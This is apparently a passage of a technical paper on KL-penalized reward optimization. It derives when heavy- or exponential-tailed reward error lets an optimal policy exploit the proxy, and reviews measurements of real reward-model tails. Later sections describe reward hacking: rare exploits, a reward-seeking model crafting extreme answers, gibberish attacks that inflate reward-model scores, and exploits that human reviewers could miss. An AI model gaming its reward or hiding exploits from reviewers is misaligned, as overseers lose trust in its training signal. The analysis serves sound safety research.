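Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues covers the exponential case. Besides the bound on the average reward described earlier, they state that the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. In the proof, they assume that the average under a tilted policy is finite for every light tail, but this is false for an exponential tail once the tilt strength reaches λ.

The inequality above repairs the proof. With any fixed s below λ, it bounds the average reward. Setting s = √d turns the right side into √d + log Z(√d)/√d, which tends to the base policy's average as d goes to zero.

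A fixed KL budget does not limit the average reward when the reward is heavy-tailed. For example, if the reward follows the power law P(U > x) = x⁻³, a policy that gets a reward above 10 million on one in 10,000 answers has an average reward about 1,500 higher than the base policy's. Its divergence is only about 0.004 nats. With the same budget, the average of a pure exponential reward with λ = 1 can rise by only about 0.09.

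### A bound that needs less information

The exact solution requires the whole function Z(s), which developers rarely know. Mroueh gives a bound for sub-gamma rewards that uses only a variance factor σ² and a scale c:

E[U] − E₀[U] ≤ √(2σ²·KL) + c·KL.

The proof starts from the same variational inequality, applied to the reward minus its base average. The sub-gamma condition replaces the logarithm of the moment-generating function by σ²s²/(2(1 − cs)), which leaves

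E[U] − E₀[U] ≤ KL/s + σ²s/(2(1 − cs)).

To minimize this over s, we substitute u = s/(1 − cs), so that 1/s = 1/u + c. The right side becomes c·KL + KL/u + σ²u/2. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when they are equal, and it is then √(2σ²·KL).

A pure exponential with λ = 1 has σ² = c = 1 and a base average of 1, so the bound limits the average to 3.41 at 1 nat and 15.5 at 10 nats. The exact values are 3.15 and 13.6. The bound has √(2d) where the exact solution has log m, so the gap between them grows with the budget, but the bound's slope still approaches 1/λ.

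Mroueh suggests that a base policy whose rewards have sub-gamma tails could raise the upper bound on reward improvement. That helps only if the extra reward is true utility. If the tail comes from reward error, the higher bound allows more exploitation of that error.

### A budget on the Rényi divergence

Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is above 1:

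D_α(π‖π0) = log E[(π/π0)^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

The average is over answers from π, and the resulting D_α is never smaller than the KL divergence. The paper's Theorem 5.2 bounds the reward gain by an expression that grows like D_α^(1/θ), where θ is the tail index. For exponential tails (θ = 1), the bound is linear in D_α.

For the pure exponential with λ = 1, the Rényi bound rises by about 3.1 per unit of divergence. A policy within a Rényi budget is also within the same KL budget, so the KL solution's limit applies too, and it is tighter, with a slope approaching 1. The Rényi bound is useful mainly for heavy tails (θ below 1), where a KL budget gives no bound.

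The best policy under a Rényi budget also has a different shape. Zhang and colleagues show that it normally multiplies each answer's base probability by a power of U − t, where U is the answer's reward, and drops answers with rewards below t. With α = 2, λ = 1 and a budget of 10, its average reward is 11.3, and 5 percent of its answers have a reward above about 14. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, 5 percent of the optimal policy's answers have a reward above 41, because exponential tilting lowers the tail's decay rate, while the Rényi policy keeps the base policy's rate.

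Using the Rényi divergence as a penalty doesn't move the threshold, however. A cutoff policy makes every answer it keeps more likely by the same factor, exp(λt), so its Rényi divergence is λt for every α, the same as its KL divergence. Scores are therefore still unbounded when β is below 1/λ. But as β falls to 1/λ, the optimal policy's average reward at most doubles under the Rényi penalty with α = 2, whereas it goes to infinity under the KL penalty.

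### Best-of-n

The average of the best of n exponential draws follows from memorylessness. Imagine n light bulbs with independent exponential lifetimes. The first failure comes after an average time of 1/(nλ). The remaining n − 1 bulbs are then as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/((n − 1)λ) on average. Adding the waits until the last bulb fails gives

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/λ = H_n/λ,

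where H_n is the nth harmonic number, roughly log n + 0.58.

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model doesn't depend on the shape of the reward's tail. If no two answers have the same reward, best-of-n multiplies the density at an answer by n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of base answers with a lower reward. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over best-of-n answers gives log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh proves the same formula by expressing any continuous reward as an increasing function of an exponential variable. When answers can tie, the formula is an upper bound.

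With λ = 1, best-of-n compares with the other policies as follows.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Cutoff policy | Best-of-n | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 3.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.62 | 5.19 | 6.48 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 7.49 | 9.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 16.6 |

The last three columns give the average reward at the same divergence. Best-of-1,000 falls 1.63 short of the optimum of 9.12. Best-of-n would need about 5,100 draws and a divergence of 7.5 nats to reach that reward.

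Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for bounded rewards, best-of-n comes close to the KL-constrained optimum as n grows. Under an exponential tail, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the optimal policy with the same KL budget instead increases with n, from 1.45 nats at n = 1,000 to 2.10 nats at n = 1,000,000.

The gap arises because best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, so its reward keeps the tail rate λ. The standard deviation of that reward stays below 1.29/λ however large n is, while the optimal policy's reward has a standard deviation equal to its average. The n-fold limit also keeps best-of-n's average reward finite under a heavy tail, provided the base policy's average is finite.

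### One budget for many prompts

Zhang and colleagues apply their budget to each prompt separately, while Mroueh limits the average divergence over prompts. The difference is large when tail rates vary. In the earlier example of 99 prompts with λ = 4 and one with λ = 0.5, a separate budget of 1 nat per prompt raises each prompt's average reward to 3.15 times its starting value.

With an average budget of 1 nat, the optimal policy can use 100 nats across the 100 prompts, and it uses about 99 of them on the single prompt with λ = 0.5. The reward on that prompt rises to about 105 times its starting value, while the rewards on the other 99 rise by 14 percent. A developer who monitored only the average divergence would see exactly 1 nat in both cases.

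### Adjusting β to hit a target

Developers can approximate a KL budget by adjusting β during training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, introduced a controller that does this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. The controller computes the relative error (KL − target)/target, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e, where e is the clipped error, so β changes by at most 2 percent per update. They used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

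Two summarization tasks used fixed KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 instead. The reward had been normalized to a variance of 1 under the base policy. A purely exponential reward with that variance would have had a threshold of 1, far above both coefficients.

Near the threshold, even a 2 percent change in β matters. The table shows how the optimal policy's divergence changes for a pure exponential with λ = 1 when the controller lowers β by its maximum step.

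| Target (nats) | β at the target | β after one step | New optimal divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.466 | 1.437 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.079 | 1.058 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 0.989 | No optimal policy |

For any KL target above about 45 nats, one maximum step down from the correct β crosses the threshold. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the original PPO work used an older adaptive rule, which halved or doubled β to keep the KL near a target. Halving the correct β would cross the threshold for any target above 0.31 nats from the base policy.

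Letting β fall below the threshold need not ruin the run, because the policy changes gradually and the controller adjusts β according to the measured divergence. It can therefore raise β again before the policy has moved far. However, β may recover too slowly. Early in training the divergence is far below the target, so β falls by 2 percent at every update. After 100 such updates it is at 13 percent of its starting value, and returning to that value takes at least another 100 updates, during which the policy can overshoot the target.

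*Pixelis* (2026) uses a controller that also reacts to the accumulated error and its rate of change, which is meant to make it settle faster and overshoot less. The controller targets a divergence of 0.15 per token and keeps β between 0.001 and 100. A lower limit on β guarantees that β stays above the threshold only if the limit exceeds 1/λ. The controller's settings may also need retuning when the target changes.

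Choosing the KL target is still a matter of judgement. In experiments with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that workable KL budgets vary with model size. In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose choosing β to maximize the average reward per nat, after shifting the reward so that the base policy's average is negative. For a pure exponential, this β is always above 1/λ. With λ = 1 and 2 subtracted from every reward, it is 1.26, at a divergence of 2.3 nats. Their search method starts from an interval whose lower end is zero, so it may try values below the threshold during the search.

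Adaptive control is now less common than a small fixed β or no penalty, and Lambert notes that the TRL library has removed its adaptive controller. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* still implements the 2019 version.

### What a budget leaves open about true utility

Kwa and colleagues expect a KL cap or target to leave average true utility near the base policy's level when the reward error is heavy-tailed. They imagine a policy that can adjust how good its answers are, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits add reward while barely increasing KL divergence, so using the KL budget to improve answers stops being worthwhile.

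Exponential error changes this argument because raising average error by one more unit takes up to λ nats. The optimal policy therefore still raises true utility wherever doing so takes fewer nats per unit than raising error. If V is Gaussian and independent of the error, the gain in average true utility approaches the limit of λσ² found earlier as the budget grows. For σ = λ = 1, a budget of 1 nat raises average true utility by 0.65. A budget of 10 nats raises it by 0.92, compared with 4.47 if the policy used all 10 nats to raise true utility.

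These gains hold for the optimal policy when the error and V are independent. The budget alone guarantees much less, since a policy 10 nats from the base policy could have an average V up to 4.47 above or below the starting value. If V has a heavy lower tail because rare answers are catastrophically bad, its average can be arbitrarily low under any positive budget. And if large errors occur mainly in bad answers, raising the budget can do the same damage as lowering β.

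Mroueh also derives upper bounds on the true reward, which limit how much it can improve but do not rule out harm. The best-of-n bound assumes that the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than a fixed amount, which excludes exponential-tailed error.

Unlike a KL budget, best-of-n guarantees that no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. Suppose one base answer in a million is catastrophic. Best-of-1,000 gives such answers at most one time in a thousand, even if they all have the highest proxy rewards. A KL budget of 5.91 nats, the divergence of best-of-1,000, permits a policy that gives them 48 percent of the time.

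## What remains of the threshold with bounded rewards and finite samples?

If the reward is capped at B, Z(s) is finite and an optimal policy exists for every positive β. A steep rise in the optimal policy's average reward as β falls past 1/λ replaces the threshold, and for smaller β the average stays close to B. Finite sampling has a similar effect to the cap, because N draws from the base policy rarely include rewards much above (log N)/λ. Estimates from these draws become unreliable once β falls to 2/λ, even though the optimal policy does not change abruptly there.

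### A cap turns the threshold into a steep rise

To see what happens near the old threshold, take the exponential density with rate λ, remove everything above B and rescale the rest. Tilting gives a density proportional to exp(δx) between 0 and B, where δ = 1/β − λ. Its average is

B/(1 − exp(−δB)) − 1/δ.

When β is above 1/λ, δ is negative and the density falls with x. At β = 1/λ, the density is flat and the average is B/2. When β is below 1/λ, the density rises toward the cap and the average is about B − 1/δ. The table uses λ = 1.

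| β | Tilt strength | Average, cap 10 | Average, cap 50 | Average, cap 500 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.11 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 | 250 | No optimum |
| 0.91 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 40.3 | 490 | No optimum |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 49 | 499 | No optimum |

The average as a fraction of B depends only on the product δB, so the width of the rise is proportional to 1/B. For the average to rise from a quarter of the cap to three quarters, the tilt strength must increase by about 7.2/B, which is 0.14 for a cap of 50 and 0.014 for a cap of 500. With a cap of 10, the increase is 0.72 and the rise is gradual. Clipping rewards above B to exactly B, instead of removing them, barely changes the results. For a cap of 50, the three middle averages become 9.7, 25.5 and 41.2.

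A high cap on the reward guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but that policy may still be bad. For example, if the reward is all error, the optimal policy for β = 0.5 and a cap of 50 has an average error of 49.

Capping only the error can increase the gain in true utility, because the tilt strength can then exceed λ and an independent Gaussian V can gain more than λσ². With λ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, V gains 2 instead of at most 1. But V accounts for only 2 nats of the policy's KL divergence, while the error accounts for 48.

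### Pass-or-fail rewards

Automatic checkers often give a reward of 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails. A checker may compare a final answer with the known solution or run a program against tests. If the base policy passes with probability p, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). The pass rate therefore changes smoothly with β. A pass rate of 90 percent requires a β of 0.23 if p is 0.1, and 0.46 if p is 0.5.

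*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β falls to zero, the optimal policy approaches the base policy restricted to passing answers. Its KL divergence from the base policy approaches −log p, where p is the base policy's probability of giving a passing answer. For p = 0.1, this limit is 2.3 nats. Under an unbounded exponential reward, the divergence instead goes to infinity as β falls to β_c.

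Wrong answers make up the same fraction of passing answers at every β, because tilting multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Suppose the base policy passes 10 percent of the time, and a tenth of those passes are wrong answers that the checker accepts. As β decreases, the share of all answers that are correct rises from 9 percent toward 90 percent, while wrong answers remain a tenth of the passes.

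That result holds only for the exact optimum. At β = 0, every policy that always passes scores the same, including one that repeats a single answer, which could be a wrong answer that the checker passes. Dymetman argues that a small positive β can also push training toward such policies, because a network may be unable to represent the restricted base policy but can easily learn to repeat one answer. His toy example has 27 three-token sequences, and the checker passes the nine whose first and last tokens match. The trained policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not represent the restricted base policy. At β = 0.1, it produced one sequence 97 percent of the time.

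Researchers differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping it for long chains of reasoning. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) disabled the KL loss when training with a checker, though its settings also list a KL coefficient of 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps a KL penalty in its analysis of GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes adding one as common.

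*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, reports runs that nearly all used rewards from checkers. It says these rewards are hard to game when the proxy equals the goal. It also recommends continuous scores over pass-or-fail ones, because a policy that never passes gets no signal about how to improve. A continuous score between 0 and 1 still has no threshold, but an unbounded score, such as how many times faster a program runs, could have one.

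### Length limits and single exploits

A language model with a length limit can give only finitely many answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers of 133 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁹⁹. One of them has the highest reward, so strictly speaking every reward model is bounded. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The same standard suits exponential tails, where the exponential shape must continue over a range many times longer than 1/λ.

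With finitely many answers, a single exploit can also produce a sudden change, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution. Suppose one answer has base probability p and a reward R, and all others have a reward of zero. By the same odds formula as for pass-or-fail rewards, the optimal policy gives that answer half the time when β is about

R/log(1/p).

The formula divides the reward R by the answer's rarity in nats, ln(1/p). For R = 20 and p = one in a billion, the result is 0.97. In an exponential tail with rate λ, this ratio equals the critical coefficient, 1/λ, at every reward level.

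An exploit can be too rare under the base policy to matter. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find token sequences that a reward model scored highly. The best sequence had a reward 1.9 above the base policy's average, but its log-probability under the base policy was about −1,340. With the KL penalty included, a policy that always produced this sequence would outscore the base policy only if β were below 0.0014.

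### How far N draws reach

The highest of N exponential draws is typically about (log N)/λ, as with best-of-n. With λ = 1, that is 13.8 for a million draws and 20.7 for a billion. *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014) gives a more exact version. If a single draw exceeds a given reward with probability τ/N, all N draws stay below that reward with probability of about exp(−τ). For λ = 1, τ = 0.05 and a million draws, that reward is 16.8, so there is about a 95 percent chance that no draw exceeds it.

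The optimal policy increasingly exceeds this range as β falls toward 1. At β = 1.1, 28 percent of its answers have rewards above 13.8, and at β = 1.01, 87 percent do. A developer who studied only a million base answers would not have seen most of what the policy produces at β = 1.01.

The threshold is also hard to detect from a finite sample, because the estimate of Z(s), an average of exp(sU) over the draws, is always finite, even where the true Z(s) is infinite. Rohwer and colleagues demonstrate this with 1,000 exponential draws. Beyond the critical tilt, the estimated average reward levels off near the largest value in the sample, which they call a finite-sample artifact. More draws raise that level but don't make the estimate converge. For a pass-or-fail variable, 20 draws were enough for an accurate estimate at every tilt.

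The limit of (log N)/λ applies to draws from the base policy, so it constrains best-of-n and any method that only reweights a fixed set of base answers. Reinforcement learning draws new answers from the current policy, so it can reach higher rewards as the policy changes. Moving from one exponential policy to another with twice the average reward takes only 0.31 nats, measured from the current policy, whatever that average is. Ten such doublings raise the average from 1 to 1,024, although the final policy is 1,016 nats from the base policy. Training could therefore reach, in small steps, rewards that no feasible number of base draws would contain. This assumes that each update generalizes slightly beyond the answers already sampled, which a real network may or may not do.

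### Estimates fail first, at 2/λ

Developers can use base answers to predict the optimal policy for a given β without training it. They weight each answer by exp(U/β) and take weighted averages, a technique called importance sampling. The variance of these weights is

Z(2/β) − Z(1/β)².

The first term is finite only if 2/β is below the tail rate, so for a pure exponential the variance is infinite when β is at or below 2/λ, which is twice the critical coefficient. At this second threshold, the optimal policy still looks ordinary, with an average reward only twice the base policy's.

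When β is between 1/λ and 2/λ, the estimates still converge, but slowly and with occasional large jumps. The probability that a weight exceeds x is x^(−βλ), a power law. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes such tails by an index k, which here equals 1/(βλ). It reports that importance sampling was very stable for k below 1/3. For k between 0.5 and about 0.7, a method that smooths the largest weights still gave useful results, and above 0.7 convergence was impractically slow. For λ = 1, k = 0.7 corresponds to β = 1.43.

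| β | Index k | Optimal average reward | Draws needed for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 100 times as many |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | Slightly more than 100 times |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 | 1,000 times |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 10¹¹ times |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 | 10¹⁰¹ times |

The last column follows from the theory of sums of power-law variables, in which the error of the average weight shrinks like N^(−(1 − k)) for k between 0.5 and 1. Vehtari and colleagues illustrate the problem with two exponentials whose rates are 1 and 1/3, the case β = 1.5. The plain estimates still jumped after 100,000 draws. Their caption assigns the rate of 1/3 to the sampling distribution, but that would give bounded weights, so the rates must be swapped.

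An estimate can be useful even if its variance is infinite. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that roughly exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient in many settings, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where this theorem applies although the mean squared error is infinite. At β = 2, exp(KL) is only 1.4.

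Near the critical coefficient, the rule gives too few draws. At β = 1.1 it gives about 2,000, which reach a reward of about 7.6, and half of the optimal policy's answers score higher. This is consistent with the theorem, because its sample size is exact only up to a factor that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies under the target. Here the standard deviation of that logarithm is 10, which is larger than the divergence of 7.6 nats.

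It is hard to tell from the sample whether the estimate is reliable. The sample variance is always finite, and Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that it can look small long before the estimate has converged. They suggest checking what share of the total weight the largest draw carries, and trusting the estimate only if the expected share is small, say below 1 percent. They also show that this check can fail. If one value in a very large set carries half of the target's probability, a sample that misses it looks reliable. The check would miss a single rare exploit in the same way.

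The threshold at 2/λ matters when developers use answers from the base model to predict how low β can safely go. It does not directly affect ordinary policy-gradient training, which does not weight answers by exp(U/β).

### Would anyone notice the extreme rewards?

In a forum version of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, Kwa and colleagues originally warned that, under a heavy-tailed reward, a policy that very rarely gives an answer with an enormous reward could be impossible to distinguish from the base policy by its actions alone.

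A reader objected that training has to sample some of these answers before the policy can learn to give them. People who read only a small fraction of the answers might miss them, but rewards large enough to change the policy despite their rarity should be easy to catch as outliers. As a much more speculative exception, the reader allowed that a model that had come to pursue reward itself might figure out how the reward function works and produce an extreme answer it had never tried. The author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". He still worried about future training methods in which the optimization happens out of sight, for instance if an agent simulates situations internally.

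The objection is strong in the heavy-tailed case. If one answer in a million is an exploit, someone who reads 10,000 answers has a 99 percent chance of missing it. A program that logs every reward would flag the exploit the first time it occurred. The post itself mentions agents that exploited physics simulations to get values thousands of times above normal.

With an exponential tail, outliers are a less reliable sign. If the policy climbs gradually, its rewards remain exponential at every stage, and the highest of a million draws is about 14 times the current average. No answer stands out in its batch, even when the average has risen a hundredfold. Comparing rewards with the base policy's would easily reveal the change, since with λ = 1 fewer than one base answer in ten trillion scores above 30. But successful training also raises the reward, so someone would still have to read the answers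 to find out whether the gain came from error or true utility.

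## Do real reward models have exponential tails?

In published measurements, the reward tails for ordinary answers fall faster than an exponential, at least as far as the samples reach. A Gaussian-like tail would mean an optimal policy exists for every positive β. But the samples contain only thousands of answers, and the threshold depends on much rarer ones. The measurements are also of the proxy reward U, and the error X can have a different tail.

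### How to recognize an exponential tail

Suppose we draw N answers to one prompt from the base policy and rank them from highest to lowest reward. About k/N of all answers score at least as high as the k-th best, so log(N/k) estimates how rare that reward is, in nats. An exponential probability plot puts this rarity on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical axis. If the tail is exponential, the points form a straight line whose slope, 1/λ, is the critical KL penalty coefficient. The points curve downward if the tail is lighter than exponential and upward if it is heavier.

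A second method uses the mean excess, the average of U − t over answers whose reward U exceeds a cutoff t. Because an exponential distribution is memoryless, its mean excess is 1/λ at every cutoff. The table shows what to expect from 16,000 draws.

| Cutoff | Answers above it | Error in 1/λ | Exponential, λ = 1 | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Power law, x⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1,600 | 2.5% | 1 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
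| Top 1% | 160 | 8% | 1 | 0.34 | 2.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 16 | 25% | 1 | 0.28 | 5 |

The error column assumes an exactly exponential tail, whose excesses have a standard deviation equal to their mean. With 160 excesses, the relative error of the mean is therefore 1/√160. Someone who looked only at the top 1 percent of a Gaussian reward could conclude that the critical coefficient is 0.34, when it is zero. Comparing the top 10 percent with the top 1 percent would reveal the mistake, because the mean excess falls by about five times its statistical error. Between the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent, it falls by only about one statistical error.

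### The weak step is extrapolation

The tail rate is a limit as the reward goes to infinity, but 16,000 draws only show the tail down to a probability of about 1 in 16,000, or 9.7 nats. Suppose a reward is Gaussian, except that one answer in ten million also gets an exponential error with rate 0.5, which makes the critical coefficient 2. The sample has a 99.8 percent chance of containing no such answer, in which case every plot looks Gaussian.

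A straight line on the plot would not be conclusive either. The top 160 rewards cover a range of only about 5/λ, while the steep rise in the earlier example of capped rewards needed a range of about 50/λ. Seeing an exponential tail continue that far would take about 5 × 10²¹ draws.

Statisticians often summarize a tail by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which samples exceed a cutoff. Its shape parameter ξ is positive for a power law, zero for an exponential and negative for a tail that ends at a maximum. ξ can't determine the critical coefficient, because as the cutoff rises it also tends to zero for a Gaussian, whose critical coefficient is zero, and for the stretched exponential exp(−√x), whose critical coefficient is infinite.

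A small difference appears at a finite cutoff, where the top 1 percent of a Gaussian gives a ξ of roughly −0.1. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) derives the number of excesses needed to distinguish two values of ξ. Adapted to compare one sample's ξ with zero, the formula requires about 780 excesses, or about 78,000 answers at that cutoff.

Zhou also shows how easily such estimates can mislead, using toxicity scores for text from four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, and the fit passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The raw scores, which are probabilities, gave values of ξ around 0.9 to 1.2. These values suggested very heavy tails, but they came from the scores' upper limit of 1. After conversion to log-odds, the estimates for the top 1 percent lay between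 −0.18 and 0.

A rescaled reward can still carry information about the threshold. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates a tail index κ for each prompt from rewards between 0 and 1. In its model, the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If a logistic function produced these scores from raw rewards, a score within a small distance u of 1 means a raw reward above about log(1/u). Under an exponential tail with rate λ, this has probability u^λ, so κ equals 1/λ, the critical coefficient of the raw reward.

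### The 2024 measurement

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They began with 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Pythia's rewards looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and an outlier on the exponential plot. (The text names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but the plots carry Starling's name, and Llama 7B-chat is not a reward model.)

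They also used the Hill estimator, which averages log(reward/cutoff) over the rewards above the cutoff. For a power law, it converges to the reciprocal of the exponent. For Starling, it was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. A steady 0.20 would suggest a tail like x⁻⁵, for which no β is large enough. But an exponential reward with λ = 1 gives a similar value, 0.17, at a cutoff of 5. Adding 5 to every reward, which doesn't change the optimal policy, lowers this to 0.09. The mean excess is 1 in both cases, so it is the better tool here.

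Random tokens are a poor substitute for a base policy. In a more realistic test, Llama 7B-chat generated 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens, and Starling scored them. The rewards were approximately normal with a left skew. The exponential plot bent downward and the Hill estimator did not stabilize. This is fairly good evidence of a tail lighter than exponential, within the range of the sample. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution or check its stability across cutoffs. The sample also mixes many different openings, so a single prompt with a small λ could go undetected.

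Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran the search for high-scoring sequences mentioned earlier. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for constructing jailbreaks. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.02 to 0.03. If the reward were Gaussian, the optimal policy would gain about five standard deviations at the same divergence. However, the search maximized reward alone, while an exponential tail depends on reward relative to rarity, so a lower-scoring but much more probable sequence could matter more.

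### Newer samples

In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complete partial answers to a mathematics competition problem, 5,000 times each. They scored the completions with Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model. Many of the score distributions were skewed, but the top 20 percent of scores closely followed a Gaussian tail. In the two cases they report in detail, the fit had an R² of 0.996 and 0.999. Plots for nine more partial answers looked similar.

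An R² near 1 is weaker evidence for a Gaussian tail than it seems, because the upper tails of smooth distributions resemble one another. If the top 20 percent were exactly exponential, comparing it with Gaussian quantiles would still give an R² of about 0.98. The reported values are higher, so they favor the Gaussian, but 5,000 draws cover the tail only down to a probability of about 1 in 5,000, or 8.5 nats.

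A Gaussian tail for each partial answer does not guarantee one for the whole prompt. Suppose every partial answer leads to Gaussian rewards with mean zero, but the variance differs between partial answers and follows an exponential distribution with mean v. Averaging exp(sU) over both steps gives

Z(s) = 1/(1 − vs²/2),

which is finite only for s below √(2/v). The reward for the whole prompt then has an exponential tail and a critical coefficient of √(v/2). Li and colleagues exclude this case by assuming an upper limit on the variance. They place no such limit on the means, which could produce an exponential tail too.

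*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds that the highest of n rewards closely follows a Gumbel distribution for n of 32 or more. This is some evidence against power-law tails, which have a different limit, but Gaussian and exponential rewards both lead to the Gumbel distribution. They differ in how much the highest reward varies. Its standard deviation approaches 1.28/λ for an exponential tail as n grows, but shrinks for a Gaussian, from 0.59 times the reward's standard deviation at n = 10 to 0.35 times at n = 1,000. The published comparison rescales the highest rewards, which removes this difference.

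### The reward–KL curve as a test

How the proxy reward grows with the KL divergence gives indirect evidence about the tail. For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain at d nats is σ√(2d), so quadrupling the divergence doubles the gain. Under an exponential tail, this maximum eventually grows in proportion to d. The table shows how much the largest possible gain increases when the divergence quadruples.

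| Change in KL divergence (nats) | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 2 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 to 4 | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 25 to 100 | 2 times | 3.7 times |

Mroueh reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found growth like √KL for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and that the 2022 experiments on helpful and harmless assistants showed similar growth for reinforcement learning. At face value, these results suggest Gaussian-like tails.

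There are several other explanations. The two curves are almost the same at small divergences, so only the later part of a run is informative. Mroueh also shows that an upper limit proportional to √KL applies to any bounded reward. That limit can be very loose, but a reward that levels off near its maximum can produce a curve resembling a square root even if its tail is exponential over a long range. A trained policy also rarely achieves the highest reward possible at its divergence. If more and more of the divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward, the curve will flatten regardless of the tail's shape.

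Best-of-n avoids the last problem because its policy follows directly from the base policy. Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, its gain over the base policy's average reward grows by a factor of 3.4 for an exponential reward and 2.1 for a Gaussian one. However, best-of-1,000 depends mostly on answers with a rarity of around 7 nats, so it reaches no further into the tail than an ordinary sample of a few thousand answers.

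### Token-space attacks

Training can produce answers that would never appear in a sample from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared in an answer. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a KL target. Midway through training, the answers were readable but used the word unusually often. Later answers repeated it a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

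In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) got extreme scores from unmodified reward models by training an attack model with GRPO and no KL penalty. A fixed rule replaced each token the attack model produced, so the reward model received gibberish instead of the attack model's fluent text. The rule either decoded the same token IDs with another model's vocabulary or shuffled the vocabulary. The table gives average scores from two Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

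| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Attack, another model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 14.8 |

These scores do not by themselves rule out a Gaussian tail. For the Llama-based model, the highest and lowest of eight random sequences differed by 1.8 on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 if the scores are Gaussian. The stronger attack's score is then 73 standard deviations above the random average. Under a Gaussian, a score that high has a probability of about exp(−2,700). But with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about exp(24,000) sequences of 2,048 tokens, so an enormous number of them would still score that high.

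The β needed to deter this attack depends on the probability of the gibberish under the base policy, which Zhang, Huo and colleagues do not report. The best sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −10 per token. At that rate, 2,048 tokens of gibberish would contribute about 20,600 nats to the KL divergence, and their 26-point advantage over GPT-5's answers would outweigh the penalty only for β below about 0.0013. Some developers have used coefficients that low. The gibberish could also be much more probable than this estimate assumes, because the attack texts repeat the same fragments, and language models usually assign a high probability to continuing a repetition.

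The attack's success also depended on length. With another model's vocabulary, gibberish cut to 1,792 tokens averaged a reward of about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged above 30. Measurements on 133-token answers may therefore poorly predict the tails for long answers.

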